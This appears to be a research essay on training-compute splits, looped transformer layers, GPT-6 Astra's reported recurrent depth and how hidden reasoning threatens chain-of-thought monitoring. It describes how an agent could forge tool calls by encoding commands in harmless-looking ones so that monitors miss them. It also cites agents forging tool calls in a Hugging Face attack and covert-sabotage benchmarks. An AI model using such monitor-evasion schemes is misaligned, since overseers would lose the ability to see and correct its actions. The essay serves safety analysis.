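The best-known disclosure of this split came with the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, when xAI said it had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Many people took this to mean that the two stages used about the same amount of compute, though the phrase could cover a range of ratios. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If the two models had the same amount of pre-training and Grok 4 used equal compute for both stages, reinforcement learning's share of training compute rose from about 9% to 50% in one generation.

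The clearest figures come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) announced a coding model trained with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, on the same pre-trained model. Post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model had. For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor said that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

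| Model | What is public | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model before September 2024 | About 100 times as much pre-training (Epoch AI) | 1% |
| Early reasoning model | $20 million and $2 million, as an illustration (Epoch AI) | 9% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" (xAI) | About 50%, if this means parity |
| Composer 1.5, 2026 | More post-training than pre-training (Cursor) | Over 50% |
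| Composer 2.5, 2026 | 85% in additional training and reinforcement learning (Cursor) | Up to 85% |

Cursor's case is unusual because it starts from Kimi K2.5, a model that another company has already paid to pre-train, so it has every reason to spend its own money on later stages. It also couldn't build feedback into that pre-training and would have to convert the finished model instead. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and the share spent on later stages may well be lower for that model.

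#### Problems with the figures

A training stage's share of computing operations can differ from its share of cost, because chips do less useful work per second in reinforcement learning, where generating text leaves much of the hardware idle. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the middle of both ranges, an operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. If the two stages used equal numbers of operations, reinforcement learning would then take 67% of the cost. At the ends of the ranges, its share could be anywhere from 43% to 88%.

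Cost is the right measure of the split between pre-training and post-training, because the penalty for latent feedback also comes mostly from idle chips, which a count of operations leaves out. A developer that reports using equal numbers of operations for the two stages may already be spending much more on post-training.

But not all post-training is reinforcement learning. Cursor's "additional training" may include a lot of next-token prediction on code, which incurs the same penalty from recurrence as pre-training. Epoch AI also points out that when a large model writes training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count toward the smaller model's total. Even if a developer published its post-training share, outsiders might not know how much of that compute went to generating the model's own attempts.

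The largest developers publish even less. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A German repost of METR's report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists training compute by area among the data that Anthropic showed the evaluators, so at least one outside group has seen numbers that the public hasn't. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed much of the evidence METR found most informative.

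### Pre-training speeds up again

Until early 2026, pre-training seemed to have stalled, so it was reasonable to expect post-training's share of compute to keep rising. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers increased pre-training compute by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used ten times more than GPT-4, but OpenAI soon retired it, and developers turned to reinforcement learning. The chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove OpenAI's progress for 18 months.

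Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 partly support this account. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models on a sample of its own code. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens in the sample (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower number means better predictions. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.91}$, or 40%, for the correct token.

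Log-perplexity measures only pre-training, so comparing it with a model's overall ability gives a rough idea of what post-training added. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this comparison in a post replying to OpenAI. The figures below are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

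| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while log-perplexity hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The blogger thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

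Then pre-training began to improve quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.225 for an internal model in November, according to 机器之心. The companies use different test data, so their numbers aren't comparable.

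The data don't establish that developers have moved computing power back to pre-training and reduced the post-training share. A base model can improve because the developer used more compute, better data or a more efficient algorithm, and log-perplexity doesn't distinguish between these causes. OpenAI credits the improvement mostly to "long term research and compute investments" without saying how much came from either. Raschka would still like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would answer much more of this question.

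Anthropic's case suggests that better algorithms can account for much of the improvement. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far less. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress had come to matter more than the size of the training run, and that much of the company's computing power goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So pre-training may be getting better without taking a larger share of compute, and post-training could be growing as fast or faster.

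Efficiency gains in reinforcement learning make it even harder to guess which way the split will move. xAI reported a sixfold improvement for Grok 4, and Epoch AI thinks there has probably been substantial progress since o1 and o3, though it calls the data thin. A developer that gets more from each unit of compute might use less on reinforcement learning because it needs less, or more because the returns have improved.

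### What the share does to the forecast

The shift toward post-training compute that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected has largely happened. If xAI's phrase means parity, post-training's share at xAI had reached about 50% by July 2025, three months after *AI 2027* appeared and almost two years before the date in its forecast. In the 17 months since, no developer has announced a frontier model that reasons through latent feedback. A company might be working on one in secret, and a new architecture takes time to develop. Still, if a low post-training share had been the main obstacle, we would expect more visible progress by now.

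Further growth in post-training's share of compute would probably bring the date forward only a little. In the cost model, the most a developer can save through conversion is $s(1-r)$. With a share of 50% and vectors that cut the cost of post-training by 10%, the developer saves at most 5% of the budget. Raising the share to 70% increases that to 7%, while keeping it at 50% and finding a training method that halves the cost increases it to 25%. The share's earlier rise from 1% to 50% made neuralese worth investigating, but the date now depends much more on the training method, so forecasts that rely mainly on further growth in the share give it too much weight.

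Policy could still push up post-training's share of compute. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. He suggests a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring as one milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but sees drawbacks in a limit based on pre-training loss, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, he warns that developers would respond by applying much more intense reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models.

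Developers might also move some next-token prediction into the later stage, which would raise the official post-training share without changing how the model learns. But if most of the extra compute went into real reinforcement learning, developers would gain more from any method that reduced the compute needed for long reasoning. A limit that applied only to pre-training could then make latent feedback more attractive, even though the limit exists partly because developers can't yet monitor their models well enough.

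## Looped layers as a cheaper route to hidden reasoning

Looped layers are another way to give a model more hidden computation, and OpenAI reportedly used them in GPT-6 Astra. They avoid most of the training cost of latent feedback, but in published experiments the gain levels off after a few loops.

### Why looped models still train in parallel

A typical looped model has three parts. A few opening layers turn the tokens into vectors, a shared block of layers processes those vectors several times with the same parameters, and a few closing layers turn the result into a prediction. Write $e_t$ for the output of the opening layers at position $t$, and $s_t^{(i)}$ for the vector there after $i$ loops. Then

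$$s_t^{(i)} = R\big(e_1, \dots, e_t,\; s_1^{(i-1)}, \dots, s_t^{(i-1)}\big)$$

where $R$ is the shared block. It receives the output of the opening layers again in every loop, which keeps the repeated processing tied to the text.

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the opening layers or the previous loop. The computer can therefore run the first loop at all positions at once, then the second loop at all positions, and so on. Take a model with 100 layers that runs its middle 50 layers three times. These are the layer steps that must follow one another in training:

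| | Text of 4,096 tokens | Text of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No loops | 100 | 100 |
| Middle 50 layers run three times | 200 | 200 |
| Latent feedback at every token | 409,600 | 3,276,800 |

The loops still add computation. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) estimates the training operations as $6 N_{\text{unroll}} D$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $N_{\text{unroll}}$ is the model's parameter count with the shared block counted once per loop. If half of a model's parameters are in the shared block, running the block four times takes 2.5 times as much training computation as running it once. But the chips stay busy, because each step still processes the whole text at once.

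Looping also fits ordinary reinforcement learning, because the model still samples tokens and every choice has a probability.

### A model with a variable number of loops

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on about 800 billion tokens. The model has only eight layers, four of which form the shared block. With 32 loops, they unfold into $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers.

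They drew the number of loops at random for each small batch, with an average of 32, so that the model would learn to work at any depth. To save computing power and memory, they used truncated backpropagation, sending gradients back through only the last eight loops. A loop takes about twice as much arithmetic backwards as forwards, so training all 32 loops fully would take about as much arithmetic as $32 + 2 \times 32 = 96$ forward loops, while truncation reduces this to $32 + 2 \times 8 = 48$. However, truncation biases the gradients, because they leave out how the block's parameters affected the earlier loops.

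Two training runs failed before one succeeded. In one, the loops mixed the positions together until the model had the same vector for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the vector from the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. Geiping and colleagues fixed this with a different arrangement of the steps that rescale the vectors and a much lower learning rate.

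The finished model improved as it ran more loops:

| Loops | ARC-Easy (school science) | SciQ (science facts) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 47.1% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 84.8% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 91.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 93.6% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 93.5% | 31.4% |

On GSM8K, accuracy rose from zero with one loop to 42.1% with 32. The model also wrote out its steps on this test, so the loops added to a chain of thought rather than replacing it. The useful number of loops also depended on the prompt. On a harder set of science questions, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, but kept rising until about 32 when it also contained 25 to 50 examples.

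To isolate the effect of looping, Geiping and colleagues trained the same design with a single pass through the block. After 180 billion tokens, the single-pass model scored 2.2% on GSM8K and the looped model scored 10.2%. The two models had the same number of parameters and the same training data, but the looped model used more computing power, equivalent to running 132 layers instead of eight. It used about as much computing power per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, yet on most general tests it was only about as good as OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters.

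### Ouro

ByteDance's Ouro models had almost ten times as much training data. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro loops its whole stack of layers. The researchers started with eight loops but cut the number to four after 3 trillion tokens because training had become unstable.

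After each loop, a small gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there. If the gate gives 20% after the first loop and 50% after the second, the cumulative probability of stopping is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$. With a threshold of 50%, the model stops after two loops. Without a correction, training tends to produce a gate that always uses the maximum number of loops. Later loops predict slightly better, so they get more weight in training, which improves them further. Zhu and colleagues prevented this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probability over several loops.

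The base models scored as follows against ordinary models about three times their size:

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 48.6% | 51.4% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MATH-500 | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.8% |

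Four loops through 1.4 billion parameters take roughly as much arithmetic as one pass through 5.6 billion, so the smaller Ouro saves memory but not computing power per token. It learned from far less data than Qwen3-4B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters, loops and tokens puts Ouro's training compute at a little over 40% of Qwen3-4B's.

However, the models differ in their training data. Ouro's last stage of base training included many questions with worked solutions, which probably explains part of its lead on MATH-500. The lead shrinks or disappears once both families are trained to write long chains of thought. On AIME 2025, the reasoning version of Ouro 2.6B scored 50.3%, compared with 51.3% for Qwen3-4B and 66.7% for Qwen3-8B.

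Zhu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on Ouro, but it produced no significant gain. The software that generates attempts quickly is built for models in which every token takes the same path, whereas Ouro can stop looping earlier on some tokens than on others. Training ran normally when they fixed the number of loops at four, but the scores still didn't improve. They suspect that small models have little left to gain after so much fine-tuning on worked solutions.

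### Loops against ordinary models at equal compute

Zhu and colleagues suspect that Ouro became unstable because small disturbances grew as gradients passed through many loops. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, studied instability in models built like that of Geiping and colleagues, and traced it to the way each loop carries over the state from the one before. They write the linear part of a loop as

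$$h_{i+1} = A h_i + B e$$

If $A$ enlarges the state by 10% per loop, the state is 21 times as large after 32 loops. In the training runs that failed, $A$ had come to enlarge the state. Prairie and colleagues restricted $A$ so that it always shrinks the state. Their model trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while an earlier design did so only at the lowest. Their looped model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 3 points higher on a broad set of tests than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.

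But a developer with more computing power can also make the model bigger. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, compared the options in nearly 600 training runs, using models with 58 to 919 million parameters and up to 16 loops. They express the benefit of looping as the number of separate copies of the block that would help as much. For $T$ loops, of which training sends gradients through the last $B$, their fitted formula is

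$$g(T, B) = \exp\big[1.112\,(1 - T^{-0.237} B^{-1.022})\big]$$

With full backpropagation, so that $B = T$, the formula gives these values:

| Loops | Computing power for the block | Worth this many separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.80 |
| 16 | 16 | 2.94 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.04 |

Two loops are nearly as good as two separate blocks, but no number of loops is worth much more than three separate blocks. Truncation reduces the benefit further. Training only the last two of eight loops takes as much compute as training four loops fully, but by the formula the truncated version is worth 2.18 separate blocks and the full version 2.50. A developer who can choose the number of loops therefore does better to use fewer and train them all. If the developer has already settled on eight, truncation can still help, because the saved compute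 can go into a larger model or more data.

When model size can also vary, no looping is best according to the formula, though two loops come close. A looped model with 344 million parameters predicted text slightly better than an ordinary one with 471 million, but took 8% more computing power to train.

*How to Loop Your Transformer*, by Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta (2026), reports a case where looped models predicted text better than ordinary ones. The ordinary models were trained on 160 tokens per parameter and the two-loop models on 80, which takes about the same computing power. This doesn't contradict the result from *Truncate or Not?*, because here the model size was fixed and the ordinary models had already seen so much data that more of it helped little. Developers often train small models this heavily to reduce the computing power needed to run them. At one size, doubling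 the number of separate layers did better than looping for similar training compute. In the smaller models, which the team ran for up to 32 loops, the gains eventually flattened, reversed or became unstable.

The most important exceptions for frontier models may be in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites a looped model of this type whose savings in computing power grew with scale. But the model's data and architecture are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

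### More reasoning, but no more knowledge

Looping layers may improve reasoning as well as lower prediction error. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped a four-layer model up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the unfolded depth (layers times loops), so each further gain of the same size required twice as many loops. On simple reasoning tasks, depth from loops helped about 1.19 times as much as depth from extra layers.

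Looping doesn't let a model store more facts. Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with 1.4 billion parameters holds about 2.8 billion bits however many times it loops. Looping did help models combine the facts they had stored. Geiping and colleagues also saw a lack of stored facts in a test of science questions, where their model's score rose from 38.2% to 49.2% when the prompt supplied a relevant fact.

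Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, tried to make up for this with extra storage. Their model had about 200 million parameters and 12 layers, each of which could run up to three times and learned when to stop. They compared it with a 36-layer model that uses the same computing power. The looped model was better at predicting mathematical text, at 1.69 bits per byte against 1.80 (lower is better), but worse at common-sense questions, scoring 50.1% against 52.3%. Allowing seven runs instead of three improved the mathematics result by only 1.7%.

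They then added banks of learned vectors that every layer could read from. The best version reached 1.62 bits per byte and 51.1%, which closed part of the gap on common sense. A wider 36-layer model, built to match the added storage, reached 53.5%. Unlike the vector memory in *AI 2027*, these banks don't change after training, so they can't carry a model's thoughts from one task to the next.

### Adding loops to a finished model

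A developer can also loop some of an ordinary model's layers. The crudest method is to repeat a block of layers without any training, but this usually makes the model perform worse. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) attributes the decline to vectors drifting away from what the later layers have learned to handle.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, avoid most of the drift by taking smaller steps. If $g$ is the block and it runs $K$ times, each run moves the vector only part of the way:

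$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \tfrac{1}{K}\big(g(x_k) - x_k\big)$$

The result stays close to what one normal pass would produce. Looping the layers refines the model's existing computation but doesn't give it a longer chain of reasoning. The largest gain was 2.6 percentage points, for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, gained at most 1.1 points on any test.

These results are weak evidence about whether the benefit shrinks as models grow, because Chen and colleagues mostly used different tests for the two models, which also differ in architecture. On a common-sense test used for both, the gains were almost equal, at 1.06 points for the smaller model and 1.14 for the larger. On difficult science questions, the gain was 2.0 points for the smaller model and between 0.2 and 0.4 for the larger.

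Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, offer a better test. These Microsoft researchers fine-tuned pairs of models on the same data, one with a loop and one without. The loop made each token about 25% more expensive. Average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 was:

| Model | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 85.9% |

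The loop improved only the smallest model. The larger ones still had room to improve on harder tests, where the 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points higher than the 4-billion one, but the loop didn't help there either. Even the smallest model gained more from a simple change to the decoding rule than from the loop. Forcing it to stop reasoning and answer shortly before its token limit raised accuracy from 44% to 54% without the loop. When the looped and unlooped versions both used that rule, the loop still added about 2.5 points at equal inference compute.

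These fine-tuning runs used at most half a billion tokens, which may be too few. Sukthanker and Cameron note that every successful conversion so far took tens of billions, including 60 to 84 billion for Qwen3-1.7B. That is only about 0.2% of the 36 trillion tokens in the model's original training, so a large developer could easily afford it. The converted model did better than an ordinary one trained on the same extra data, but worse than a larger base model. Conversion therefore works, but nobody has published evidence that it helps a large model.

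### The cost of serving a looped model

Looping reduces the memory a model's parameters take up. At 16 bits per parameter, Ouro 1.4B needs about 2.8 gigabytes and a 4-billion-parameter model needs 8. This saving is valuable on a phone, but a company with data centres has less to gain because one copy of the parameters can serve many users at once.

Looping increases the time and computing power needed for each token, because the loops must run in sequence and each must read the block's parameters again. On an Nvidia H100 chip, Sukthanker and Cameron's looped models took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long per token, and total output fell by about a fifth. They also found that an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model took only 1.4 times as long per token as the looped 0.8-billion-parameter model and scored 83%, compared with the looped model's 48%.

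Looping can also use up the memory it saves. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, the attention cache normally stores separate entries for every loop. Four loops through all layers make the cache four times as large, and each user needs their own. On long chains of thought, the extra cache memory can easily exceed the memory saved on parameters.

Looping is worthwhile for a developer that serves reasoning models if it shortens the chain of thought enough or improves the answers. A model that does twice the work per token has to write half as many tokens to use the same total computing power. An overseer would then have half as much text to read, and more of the reasoning would be hidden in the computation between tokens.

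One way to reduce the delay is to run the loops side by side. In the parallel version that Ekbote and colleagues tested, each loop takes its input from the previous loop at the previous token, which is already finished:

$$h_t^{(k)} = F\big(e_t + h_{t-1}^{(k-1)}\big)$$

The original design lost quality with more loops, but Ekbote and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the token's vector and the incoming state separately before combining them. Their version matched or beat ordinary looping.

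This has the same structure as the repeated passes that Wang and colleagues used to approximate latent feedback in pre-training, so the two approaches are effectively the same over a few tokens. The hidden chain is still short. With four loops, the fourth loop at token 100 builds on the third at token 99, which builds on the second at token 98, which builds on the first at token 97, and that first loop starts from a plain token.

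### A step towards neuralese or a substitute for it

At five serial operations per layer, Ouro 1.4B performs 480 operations before each token and Ouro 2.6B performs 960. Qwen3-235B performs 470 without any loops. Geiping and colleagues' model performs 660 at 32 loops and would need about 500 loops to exceed Arike's limit of 10,000 operations. Developers have little reason to go that far, because 16 loops bring 95% of the possible gain in Xiong and colleagues' formula. Looping a small, fixed number of times is mainly a substitute for neuralese. It gives a model some extra depth for a predictable amount of compute, but the model still needs its written chain of thought for long problems.

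However, small changes to a looped model could remove the limit on its depth. Geiping and colleagues tried starting each token's loops from the final vector of the previous token. This form of latent feedback worked without extra training and saved one or two loops per token. But they had designed the loops to settle on the same result from any starting vector. To the extent that the loops do so, the starting vector saves time but can't carry a hidden argument from one token to the next.

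Sharing the cache between loops could matter more. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues let later loops overwrite the entries of earlier ones, and the model did no worse on a conversation test. Early loops can then read what late loops stored for previous tokens, which, as Sheffield and colleagues pointed out, makes serial depth grow with the length of the text. A company might share the cache just to reduce its serving costs.

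A model that had never trained with a path from later loops at one position to the first loop at the next would probably make little use of it. Training with the path from the start would bring back the main drawback of latent feedback, because the first loop at each position would have to wait for later loops at the previous one. Looped models train efficiently only because they lack this path, and its absence also limits their depth. A developer could pre-train with a fixed number of loops and open the path only in reinforcement learning, but none of these experiments tried that.

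## GPT-6 Astra, the first reported use in a frontier model

All the looped models with published designs are small compared with frontier models. On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used looped layers in GPT-6 Astra, which the company released two days later. That would make Astra the first frontier model known to have them. The report relied on an unnamed source, and OpenAI responded without confirming or denying it.

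### The report and OpenAI's reply

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that a source "with knowledge of Astra's development" told The Information that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth". The Information compared the design to Geiping and colleagues' model. According to Arike, it also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

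The article also claimed that the technique "obscures some or all of the AI's reasoning". That would be surprising, because extra loops don't stop a model from writing a chain of thought. Raschka suggested that the journalist either had misunderstood looping or was describing another technique.

A few hours later, Jakub Pachocki replied for OpenAI. He wanted to keep "confused reporting" from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture. When Hashim's publication, Transformer, asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

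In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka considers looping highly likely, but he points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would fit Pachocki's statement equally well. In December, draganover (2026) still described Astra only as "reportedly" looped in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

| Claim about Astra | Where it comes from |
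|---|---|
| It uses looped layers | The Information's unnamed source |
| OpenAI limits the looping to keep the chain of thought legible | The Information |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, in public |
| Its chain of thought is somewhat harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's safety report on Astra |
| It runs three or four loops | Arike's guess |

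### What a factor of two allows

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so call it $N$. If each layer performs five serial operations, Astra performs at most

$$2 \times N \times 5 = 10N$$

before it writes a token. With the 120 layers that Alexander assumes for illustration, that makes 1,200. For Astra to reach Arike's limit of 10,000 operations, GPT-4 would need 1,000 layers, more than ten times as many as GPT-3. For Roger's limit of 100,000, it would need 10,000 layers. So Astra is almost certainly far below both limits, provided that Pachocki counts depth in roughly this way.

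We can infer much less from his statement about the number of loops. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, Astra could reach the maximum depth of 240 by running 60 layers four times or 30 layers eight times. Arike estimates three or four loops because he assumes that Astra has somewhat fewer distinct layers than GPT-4, but at least half as many.

If GPT-4 has 120 layers, any model with 60 to 240 layers is within a factor of two of it, so two of OpenAI's current models could differ in depth by a factor of four. Astra may therefore be a bigger step up in depth from its predecessor than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests.

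Pachocki didn't say whether the loops share a cache. If they do, each token could stay within the bound while a hidden chain of computation runs through the whole text. There is some reason to doubt that OpenAI used a shared cache, because Raschka reports that it halved memory use in the small looped model Nanbeige but made the model worse. The released version of Nanbeige has separate caches.

Whether Astra counts as a neuralese model depends on the definition:

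| Definition | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 serial operations without text (Roger) | Almost certainly not |
| More than 10,000 (Arike) | Almost certainly not |
| A vector can pass through the network "an arbitrary number of times" | Not if the number of loops is fixed; unclear if OpenAI can raise it or if the loops share a cache |
| The model reuses the same weights before it writes any text | Yes, if the report is right |
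| Latent feedback and vector memory, as in *AI 2027* | Nobody has reported either |

### Why researchers disagreed about the danger

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains the reassuring view, that an overseer should worry about how deep a model is, whether or not the depth comes from loops. Suppose an evil plan takes 1,000 layers of processing. A 100-layer model has to write down its progress about ten times, which gives a monitor ten chances to notice. Looping the 100 layers ten times would remove those chances, but so would building a model with 1,000 layers. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody objected to the increase. If Astra's depth is now equivalent to, say, 180 layers, OpenAI has only used loops to continue that trend.

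Because each loop increases the compute needed per token, Alexander infers that OpenAI found the best balance between token quality and quantity at two to four loops. He asked an AI model, Claude Fable, to estimate the gain from doubling depth, and its answer was 0.03 of a GPT generation for loops and about 0.25 for real layers. A language model's guess is weak evidence, but small-scale experiments also show that adding loops soon stops helping.

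Raschka calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" and credits most of Astra's performance to better training methods and data. Astra writes fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same accuracy. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and few people worried that Sol was much harder to interpret than Luna. He thinks stronger models write less because they have fewer mistakes to correct. He would be concerned if looped models wrote misleading chains of thought more often than ordinary ones, but he sees no strong evidence that they do.

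The comparison with Luna is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can use fewer tokens either by making fewer mistakes or by doing more reasoning steps without writing them down.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was far more worried. He first wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". After Pachocki's reply, he welcomed the information about depth but noted that OpenAI might have a "dial" that it had set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily improve Astra's performance by running it with many more loops, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. He would be much less concerned if extra loops added little. He also asked whether Astra's hidden reasoning was above the existing trend, and whether its design made it natural to increase depth enormously in the next model.

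Arike agrees that a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary model of the same depth, but looping concerns him more because it makes depth so easy to increase. A deeper ordinary model is slower and more expensive to train from the start, and developers can't add depth when running it. They can train a looped model with few loops and then try more. Geiping and colleagues rarely used 64 loops in training, yet their model could use 64 afterwards. However, Loopie, the largest looped model Arike found in the literature, runs only two loops. It has 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active for each token.

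Greenblatt's concern came partly from the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents forged tool calls. He describes how an agent with strong latent reasoning could make such forgeries very hard to detect. The agent would encode a real command inside a harmless-looking one. Its own software would decode and run the real command, then hide the result in a harmless-looking reply. Neither the chain of thought nor the record of tool calls would reveal this.

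Such a scheme probably needs more depth than Astra has. Arike cites a rough estimate by the researcher Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, was among those who feared that OpenAI had started a race towards increasingly recurrent models. Such a race would be a problem even if Astra itself is safe, because competitors who see looping succeed have no reason to stop at the depth OpenAI chose. Kokotajlo's first response, which Hashim quotes, was a string of expletives with no argument, but *AI 2027* makes clear why he was alarmed.

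### How much models can do without a chain of thought

Outsiders can investigate Greenblatt's question about the trend by making a model answer immediately and seeing how hard a problem it can still solve. Researchers express the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics, with a doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times used in that study.

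A larger study, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and a group of co-authors, covers 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. They used 43 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related reasoning, and used prompts and output restrictions to keep the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. Human times came from existing data, small trials or estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

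$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

The time horizon is the point where this chance is 50%, so that $\log t = a/b$.

Ward and colleagues put GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes and found that the horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. They also measured a problem's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to answer it correctly in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can do about 1,500 tokens' worth of reasoning without writing it out. Progress was about twice as fast with a chain of thought, because most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

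If the trend continued, the best models would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to recognise that it is being tested or to decide whether to follow an instruction. Three minutes is probably too little for complex plans to gain power, while 25 minutes would allow much more subversion. These figures are lower bounds, since the tests may not bring out a model's full ability and a model could hide reasoning in innocent-looking text.

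Ward and colleagues didn't include Astra. Rohan Subramani, who ran his own tests on it, mentions "initial indications" that its horizon is 30 minutes, ten times that of GPT-5.5. At one doubling every 373 days, a tenfold increase should take

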